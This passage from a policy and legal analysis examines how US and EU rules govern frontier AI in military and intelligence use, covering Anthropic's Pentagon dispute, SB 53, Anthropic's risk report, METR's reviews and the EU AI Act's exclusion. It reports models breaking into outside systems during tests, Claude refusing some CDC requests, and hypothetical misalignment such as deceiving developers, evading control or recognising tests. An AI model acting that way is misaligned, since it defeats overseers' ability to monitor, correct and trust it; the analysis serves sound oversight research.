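The rulings conflict less than they appear to, since the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But the two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin's finding of retaliation is convincing for the February 27 posts, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" and went far beyond choosing a supplier. The D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower exclusion, which an unwanted contract term explains fairly well.

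On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the remaining designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

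### Whether a vendor should set the limits

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the president and the secretary must "determine how best to balance the competing risks". Thayer (2026) made a similar point for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. In his view, a company may decline the government's business, but an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it.

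This argument is strongest against a vendor that wants to approve individual operations. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot wait for a company's approval. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. A fixed limit is much less dangerous than a case-by-case veto because the Pentagon knows about the limit in advance and can buy a different model for the prohibited work.

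Anthropic's argument about reliability is also strong, because a developer knows a lot about where its model fails. An engine maker that refused to certify its engine for a particular aircraft would not be taking control of the air force. Anthropic's argument about surveillance is harder to defend as a reason for a private veto, because whether the government should be able to profile its citizens with purchased data is a political question that Congress has a much better claim to answer than a company does. But Congress had not answered it, and Anthropic was not obliged to supply the means for such profiling in the meantime.

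Former service secretaries and retired senior military officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity.

Anthropic's limits are a poor substitute for public rules, even for people who agree with them. A usage policy covers one company's model, and the company can loosen it to win a contract, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions. The policy is also hard to enforce. Anthropic cannot see what users ask Claude on the Pentagon's systems or block a prohibited use, so Lin's order describes the policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit".

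### What other developers accepted

The court papers contain much less about other developers' terms. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many vendors that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed that deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He later apologized for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). His criticism is therefore poor evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work, though it suggests that the deal included some technical protection.

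The Pentagon had already planned to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reported classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business but did not give their terms.

If officials followed the January memorandum, every AI contract signed after July 8 allows any lawful use. The contracts could still differ in ways that are important for safety. One developer might promise to report dangerous faults or keep its own engineers involved, while another only delivers a model. Outsiders would need to read the contracts to find these differences.

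### What "any lawful use" permits

The phrase makes a contract exactly as strict as the law, so its effect depends on how much the law restricts. The table shows its effect on the four uses discussed so far and on the kind of surveillance that Anthropic refused.

| Use of the model | Anthropic's policy | "Any lawful use" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering soldiers' questions about pay | Allowed | Allowed |
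| Summarizing intercepted foreign messages | Allowed | Allowed |
| Profiling millions of Americans from purchased records | Prohibited | Allowed if buying and searching the records is legal |
| Proposing strike targets to an officer | Apparently allowed | Allowed, subject to the law of war |
| Controlling a drone that selects and attacks targets alone | Prohibited | Allowed, subject to the law of war and Pentagon policy |

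No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it is a department policy that the secretary of defense can rewrite. Even if a contract defined "lawful" to include compliance with Pentagon policy, the Pentagon could still change the limit without asking the developer.

The limit on surveillance has a similar problem, because NSPM-11 forbids it only when it is "unauthorized or unlawful". NOTUS reported that the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. Such a law would narrow what every company's "any lawful use" contract permits.

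The phrase "any lawful use" also changes who enforces the limit. Under Anthropic's policy, a domestic surveillance program would have breached the contract even if it was legal. Under the new wording, the developer would have to show that the program broke the law, which is difficult for a company that cannot see the prompts. A defense official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for keeping the use of AI lawful. This rule assigns blame sensibly, but it doesn't help an operator who cannot know that a model is unreliable.

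### Limits on use and requirements on the model

Anthropic's two prohibitions restrict how people use Claude. They do not require anyone to test whether Claude follows instructions, reports uncertainty or stays within its permissions. Neither prohibition applies if a model overstates its confidence in the strike targets it proposes, because an officer still makes the decision.

A contract could instead allow every lawful use and require the developer to disclose its safety tests, deliver a model that passes the Pentagon's own tests, and report dangerous behavior within hours. The January memorandum rules out restrictions on lawful applications but doesn't forbid terms like these. They would also be compatible with NSPM-11's ban on vendors disabling a model. They wouldn't give a company a veto, though the pressure to deploy within 30 days would make them harder to negotiate.

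Training can blur the distinction, because a developer can build a limit on use into a model by training it to refuse a task. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. Stanciuc reports that the D.C. Circuit cited built-in restrictions that had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A refusal can usefully protect against illegal requests, but it can look much like a malfunction to the user.

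The court's reading of "manipulate" could therefore discourage safety work. Developers train models to accept correction and refuse harmful instructions. Because the majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", a secretary of defense could argue that such training denies the government a function it wants, even if its purpose is safety. A court might not extend the ruling that far, since Anthropic had also refused a contract term, but a cautious developer could still remove safeguards from its military models.

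Claude Gov already had fewer safeguards than the version sold to businesses. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial model's safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, which it cannot act on and Anthropic cannot see. The scores could help the Pentagon find misuse if it reviews them. They would be less useful for finding misalignment, because a harmless prompt can still lead to a harmful action.

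The same order provides some of the best public evidence that the Pentagon tests frontier models. Before each new version of Claude goes into use, the department and outside cloud providers run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with that of other models and with human answers. Anthropic responds to questions but does not run or supervise the tests. Once installed, the model doesn't change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. A correction requires a new model, which the Pentagon also tests.

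That arrangement gives the Pentagon a good deal of control over which model it runs. Whether testing would detect a misaligned model depends on the prompts used. Prompts that imitate ordinary work could miss a rare fault or a model that recognizes the test.

In his memorandum, Michael described Claude as "a black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and government lawyers later argued that a developer could introduce vulnerabilities that are hard to detect. If the Pentagon's tests can't find a flaw that a developer put in deliberately, they may well miss one that arose by accident in training. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. Replacing Anthropic freed the Pentagon from two limits on use, but whatever model came next would be just as hard to check.

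## Rules on AI developers that reach military users through the model

An agency exempt from safety rules can still receive a model whose developer had to follow some. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy frontier models from companies that also sell to the public. If a law requires such a company to check a model for dangerous behavior before release, military users benefit from that work even when no rule requires the Pentagon to repeat it.

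This indirect protection has limits. A developer tests how the model behaves in general, not how it behaves when 60 officers at one headquarters use it to propose strike targets. The developer may retrain the model for classified work after the main tests, and it may not tell the military everything it found in them.

### The executive order on frontier models

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026, a few days before NSPM-11. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a pre-release review of powerful models.

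The review begins with a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The NSA director consults other officials and decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for that decision while the model is in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

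Under the order, a participating developer needs to provide only access to the model, not a safety plan, training records or its own test results. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

The order does not address misalignment. Like the tests planned under NSM-25, the benchmark measures a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. If a targeting model understated its uncertainty to get its proposals accepted, fixing that fault would probably not change its hacking score. Klare counts protection against releasing models with undetected flaws among the restraints in the June directives, but this overstates what the test does, because it looks for only one kind of ability.

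A high score doesn't restrict military use either, and a unit that breaks into foreign networks would want a model that scores well. The NSA runs the benchmark and uses AI itself, so at least one exempt agency should learn the results. The order provides for sharing them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention the military commands that might deploy the model.

Other government testing could add a little. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the review to build on the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to Biden's AI Safety Institute. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

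Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in May that the administration was considering a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test models deployed to federal, state and local governments. The plan would have made testing a condition of government use, whatever the developer wanted. The June order contains no such requirement.

### The confidential framework

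The White House decided not to publish the framework that the order called for. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on August 4 that only companies that might take part would see the details. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting on the draft that day. The following week, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House said it had finished the framework.

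The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that people defending the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. He was right to separate the two, because a developer could train a model to do well on a published hacking test, but publishing who receives a model and what happens after a worrying result would give nobody that advantage. Semafor also reported a worry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they know little about.

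Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the framework went beyond the order by adding tests for deception or loss of control. They also can't tell whether an agency that plans to use a model will see its test results.

The program may be less voluntary than the order suggests. Forlini reported that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market, and then worked with the company on the models' security before they became available again. This would give developers a good reason to cooperate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Such a regime could be fairly effective against hacking risks, but it would depend on what officials chose to demand in each case.

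### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The main binding duties on US developers come from two state laws. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March that align the New York law with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

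Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) identifies four main duties under SB 53. A developer must publish a safety framework, post a report before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties, send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and report critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

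| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| State agency responsible | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
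| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The computing total includes later retraining as well as the original training, so a covered model is still a frontier model after a developer adapts it for classified work.

SB 53 deals with misalignment more directly than OMB's rules or the 2026 defense act. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

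- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and reduces these risks. The Pentagon is a user, so a model that escaped its operators' control on a military network would fit the third item if the harm were large enough.

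### What the exclusion for federal activity does

SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This is one of several exemptions that amendments added to the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The exemption removes a kind of risk from the definition, whereas OMB's exclusion removes whole systems. A developer doesn't have to assess the risk that its model will help the Air Force plan a lawful strike that kills more than 50 people. But it still has to assess whether the model might evade control, even if it sells the model to the Air Force.

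The wording does not settle the harder case of a model that causes deaths against its operators' wishes during a lawful operation. It would be odd to call such behavior an activity of the federal government. But a government lawyer could answer that the operation as a whole was lawful, especially since the law of war excuses reasonable mistakes.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and this clause may matter more in practice. If a Pentagon contract prohibited the company from disclosing incidents on a classified network, the contract would override the duty to report them. Developers can also redact their published documents to protect national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can.

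New York's exclusions are probably similar, given the purpose of the March amendments. The law's territorial limit could leave out a model that a company built elsewhere and supplied only to a military network outside the state.

### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 53's reporting duty is much narrower than its definition of risk. The committee noted that amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Developers must report four kinds:

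- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth doesn't require an injury, so it could give early warning of a misaligned model. But it covers only deception of the developer, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The targeting model that understated its uncertainty would be deceiving an officer, so the developer would probably have nothing to report to California. S. 4656, the Gillibrand bill, would require a report to the Pentagon in such a case.

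Incidents in the summer of 2026 show how high SB 53's bar for reporting is. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then found that Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged Claude's behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. SB 53 probably didn't require a report on Claude's break-ins, because they involved no deception, deaths or enormous damage. Yet a military hacking unit would need to know that a model may ignore signs that it is attacking the wrong computer.

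California also has limited means of finding violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These work poorly for a classified deployment, where witnesses hold security clearances and could go to prison for disclosing what they know. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that both state laws may also conflict with the Trump administration's efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

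### What developers' own frameworks commit them to

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers write those frameworks themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company judges and limits the most serious risks from its models, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" addresses its legal duties. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized both. He wrote that the third version of the policy had dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. He also called the compliance framework weaker and said it had no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models.

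Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has value because a fixed test can become useless within months. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company can change the policy at any time, so a military customer can't rely on the policy's commitments unless the contract repeats them.

Other companies have treated misalignment as less settled than weapons or hacking. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework placed models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards in its research categories, separate from the risks for which it set firm thresholds. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework added the risk that models might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down.

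### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misalignment in unusual detail and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from it as low for models as they stood on July 15. According to Anthropic's definition, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation inside the model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. An honest mistake doesn't count, so a model that repeated an outdated entry from a target database would not be misaligned.

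This definition of "aligned" may differ from a military user's. If Claude refused a lawful order because its constitution required it to, Anthropic could call the model aligned while the Pentagon called it defective. A favorable risk report therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will do what a commander intends.

Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into three parts. The first is known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists but expects to cause little catastrophic harm. The second is unknown "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear across many situations. Anthropic considers a severe form very unlikely, partly because training and testing should have revealed it. The third is unknown "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic also expects little harm from this, but is less confident.

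The third part matters most for defense and intelligence agencies, because they use models in conditions that a developer can't easily reproduce. For example, a company can't test a model on real intercepted messages if its staff aren't allowed to read them. Mowshowitz raises the related objection that the narrow condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

The report describes eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Most take place at AI companies, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. The last is "undermining decisions within major governments". A model that slanted summaries for intelligence analysts could fit that description, although a single bad strike might be too small to count as catastrophic.

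Anthropic also argues that customers' use of its models is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own use. Its safeguards for internal use include automated review of what the models have done and software that blocks certain actions. On classified systems that Anthropic can't see, the Pentagon would have to provide any such monitoring itself.

The summer's break-ins are evidence against relying too much on monitoring, even by the developer. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation, and that the company noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests.

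### METR's reviews

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

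The review was fairly light, and the reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions after the company read the draft.

A military customer should be more worried by their reasoning than reassured by their conclusion, because a model that is safe only because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it improves, even if its aims stay the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the Pentagon meets Hegseth's 30-day goal for adopting new models, it could be using a considerably stronger model before anyone has reviewed the developer's next report.

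Outside review also doesn't guarantee that customers see the evidence. METR had much better access for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The Pentagon, which already holds companies' secrets under contract, could ask for the unredacted version before it buys a model, but no public rule requires it to do so.

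### Models made only for government

Models made for classified work have different safeguards from public ones. Claude Gov lacks the commercial version's real-time safeguards, and Anthropic also trained it to refuse less often when it handles classified material. Fewer refusals make sense for an analyst who routinely works with documents about weapons and attacks, but retraining a model to refuse less could also change its other behavior.

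Less is public about differences in testing. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other Claude models. That assurance is useful for the first versions, but it comes from the seller and doesn't show that Anthropic repeats every test on each later version.

The constitution may not apply unchanged to government models either. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes it as a document for Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic's definition of misalignment depends partly on the constitution, so a government model trained to a different standard would need its own assessment. The August report's main argument covers Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model, neither of which is a version made for government.

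SB 53 would normally require a public report for a new government-only model, because "deploying" a model includes making it available to any third party, such as a federal agency. It also requires a report for a substantially modified version of an existing model. A developer could argue that light retraining for classified work is not a substantial modification, or could redact most of the report on security grounds.

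### The federal bills of late 2026

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules for developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

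The effect of these bills on a model supplied only to government is uncertain and would depend on when each bill's duties begin. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If "release" meant public release, a company could deliver a model to the Pentagon without approval. If it included delivery to any customer, a civilian regulator would have authority over a military model for the first time, and the Pentagon would probably ask for an exemption.

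The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is more likely to avoid this problem because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could examine a model during training, before the company decided whether to sell it to banks or to the NSA. That would help only if the evaluators could also examine the version retrained for government use, which may require clearances. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

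Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its main attraction is that a civilian agency would oversee AI. Trahan argued that AI oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A civilian regulator could publish more about a public model than the NSA does, and the military would benefit from outside researchers' criticism. For a government-only model, the regulator would face the same secrecy as everyone else.

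The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Military contractors already have a defense against some such claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from state-law claims over designs the government had approved, provided they had warned the government of any dangers they knew about and it did not. It is uncertain whether courts would apply that defense to a new federal law or to a frontier model, which developers don't design the way engineers design a helicopter. If courts did, a developer would have a strong financial reason to tell the Pentagon what its tests had found.

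## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military, defence and national security uses

The EU AI Act places safety duties on companies that supply AI and organizations that use it. It bans a few practices, requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Article 2(3) excludes military, defense and national security uses. This exclusion depends on why someone supplies or uses the AI, whereas the US exclusion depends on the computer system that contains the model.

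### The wording of Article 2(3)

Article 2 of the EU AI Act defines the act's scope, and its third paragraph has three parts. Under the first, the act does not apply outside "the scope of Union law" and does not affect the member states' authority over national security, even if a state has entrusted that work to a private company.

The main exclusion comes next. It covers AI systems that someone places on the market, puts into service or uses "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Four phrases determine how far it reaches:

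- "Where and in so far": the exclusion follows the purpose, so one system can be exempt for one task and covered for another.
- "Exclusively": a mixed purpose doesn't qualify. The act would cover a camera system that a company sells to ports for catching both saboteurs and cigarette smugglers.
- "With or without modification": an army can retrain a commercial chatbot for its own needs or use it exactly as the developer sold it, and its use is exempt either way.
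- "Regardless of the type of entity": the exclusion extends to private contractors. A company that builds targeting software only for armies has no duties under the act for that software.

The last part of the exclusion concerns AI that is not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there. The act normally covers foreign suppliers and users of such AI. Under this exception, the Pentagon could run a model in Virginia and send its summaries to a German army headquarters without being subject to the act.

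Under Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, suppliers and users decide for themselves whether a purpose is exclusively military, and their decision is reviewed only if a regulator or a court challenges it. In the US, an agency official determines whether a system is a national security system. Because the Act's rules never apply to exempt uses, suppliers and users don't need a waiver, and nobody has to count those uses or report them to a parliament.

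### The treaty basis

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives the reasons for the exclusion. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own. For national security, the recital cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties, under which national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state. It also cites the operational needs of security work and the national rules that already govern it. For military uses, it also cites the EU's separate treaty provisions on defense policy and describes public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

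Article 4(2) is a good reason to keep EU regulators out of an intelligence agency's operations, but a weaker reason to exempt the agency's suppliers. The preamble of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), cites treaty articles on the internal market and data protection as its legal basis. A rule about what a company must test before it sells a product is an ordinary market rule, and the EU already regulates how governments buy military equipment.

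The argument based on international law is similarly limited, because the law of war sets no tests for AI models and doesn't govern an intelligence agency's watchlist in peacetime.

### How the exclusion grew

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes, on the ground that the EU treaties have separate rules for foreign and security policy. The draft did not exclude national security uses.

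The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, added national security to the exclusion later that year, during Slovenia's presidency. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) criticized the Slovenian text for leaving unclear whether the act would cover a system that a company developed on its own initiative to sell only to armies, and whether "military" included work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping.

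The exclusion in the final act applies to companies as well as governments, because it covers any system placed on the market exclusively for military purposes, whoever supplies it. Peacekeeping probably counts as a military purpose. But Recital 24 lists "humanitarian purposes" among the uses that the act covers, so an army that used its drones to find earthquake survivors could be subject to the act for that work.

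The Council's stated reasons now appear in the recital. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, identifies another. In 2020, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that governments could not avoid EU privacy law merely by invoking national security when they gave orders to private companies. The member states responded in 2021 by seeking an exclusion for both public and private bodies in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy, which never became law. Vogiatzoglou notes that almost the same wording then went into the AI Act.

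The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's narrower exclusion. Opponents of the Council's version feared that governments would describe ordinary surveillance or border control as national security, a term that member states define differently. A recent example was Pegasus, spyware that several European governments had used, in some cases against journalists and opposition politicians. Vogiatzoglou calls that affair a bad precedent for using national security to avoid EU oversight.

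Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the act became law in 2024. The Council got its exclusion for national security and for private entities. The final article also contains the word "exclusively", which the Council's 2022 draft omitted. The opening sentence of Recital 24 still lacks the word, so a government could cite the recital to support a wider exclusion. That argument should fail, because a recital cannot override the article it explains.

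### Systems that move between military and civilian use

Most frontier models have both military and civilian uses. Recital 24 covers three situations in which a system moves from one use to the other.

| Situation | Does the act apply? | Who must ensure compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police borrow a military system | Yes, even for temporary use | The police, unless the system already complies |
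| An army uses a civilian system | Not to the army's use | The supplier, for its civilian sales |
| A company sells one system for both purposes | Yes, except to the army's own military use | The supplier |

A police force might borrow an army system for one weekend to identify people in drone video of a demonstration. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) expect that most military systems would count as high-risk when police use them. The systems would then need the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. Constantino and van der Linden doubt that anything guarantees compliance, which seems justified because the police didn't build the system and the army may refuse to release the classified test records the police would need.

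The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the act lists by field, such as policing and employment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates will generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed. The amendment left Article 2(3) unchanged.

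Until December 2027, the police force in this example therefore mainly has to obey the act's bans, most of which have applied since February 2025. These bans restrict police use of live facial recognition in public places.

An army that uses a civilian AI system is partly protected by the work the supplier did for other customers. If the system is high-risk, the supplier must test it, build in logging and make human oversight possible, and those features remain when a soldier uses it. A hospital or bank that uses a high-risk system must also assign trained people to oversee it and tell the supplier about serious incidents. These duties on users do not apply to an army, so the supplier may never learn that the system failed.

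Vogiatzoglou predicts that a company selling to both civilian and military buyers will make at least two versions of its product, one that complies with the act and one that does not. The second version would be necessary only if compliance made the product worse for military use, since otherwise the company could sell the compliant version to everyone. Vogiatzoglou also suggests that developing a separate system just to avoid the act might not be profitable. The exclusion may matter least for ordinary office software and most for products that have no civilian market.

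### The four uses in a European ministry

Suppose a European defense ministry and its country's intelligence agency use one frontier model for the same four tasks as their American counterparts.

| Use | Under the AI Act? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering soldiers' questions about pay | Probably | Pay administration is not clearly a military purpose |
| Summarizing intercepted messages | No, if only for national security | Using the summaries in ordinary criminal cases would bring that use under the act |
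| Proposing strike targets | No | Exclusively military |
| Controlling an armed drone | No | Exclusively military |

The payroll assistant is hard to classify. A ministry could argue that paying soldiers is part of defence, and Recital 24 refers broadly to AI "in the context of military and defence activities". But the recital bases the exclusion on lethal force and operational needs, which have little to do with a housing allowance, and the Court of Justice interprets security exceptions strictly. If the act applies, the ministry's supplier must ensure that soldiers know they are dealing with AI. Automated deductions from pay might also be a high-risk employment use, though the duties for such uses begin only in December 2027.

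Moving the assistant to a classified network would not change this result, because its purpose would stay the same. In the US, the move would end the civilian duties. The European test is better in this respect, because a wrong calculation costs a soldier the same money whether or not the computer is classified.

The exclusion removes the act's bans as well as its testing duties for military, defence and national security uses. For example, the act generally bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, but it does not stop an intelligence agency from using AI to infer a suspect's emotions. The 2024 US framework was stricter on that point while it was in force.

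The exclusion also removes duties that could help against misalignment. According to the 2026 amendment, the high-risk requirements address risks including "unpredictable model behaviour" and poor robustness. A model that proposes strike targets could have both faults, but the act doesn't require anyone to test for them.

### Whether the Court of Justice could narrow the exclusion

The main argument that Article 2(3) is narrower than it looks rests on two rulings of October 6, 2020. In *Privacy International*, the Court considered a British law that let the government order telephone and internet companies to give bulk data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made such companies keep data about all their customers. The governments argued that these laws concerned national security and so fell outside the EU's directive on electronic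 privacy, which excludes state security.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a national-security purpose cannot by itself "render EU law inapplicable". Under the ruling, the directive does not apply when a state agency intercepts messages with its own equipment, but it does apply to a telephone company's work when the state orders the company to collect or transmit data. EU Law Analysis (2020), a legal blog, traced this distinction to earlier cases that had limited the exclusion to activities of the state "unrelated to fields in which individuals are active".

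In the rulings, the Court allowed governments to order companies to retain everyone's data for a limited time when the country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A court, or an independent administrative body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat exists and that the government has met the conditions.

Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) contradicts these rulings by exempting private companies as well as the state. On this view, the Court could apply the AI Act to a contractor despite the words "regardless of the type of entity", because the Court's case law interprets the treaties, which rank above the act. Constantino and van der Linden argue, more modestly, that the treaties did not require the EU to exempt national security.

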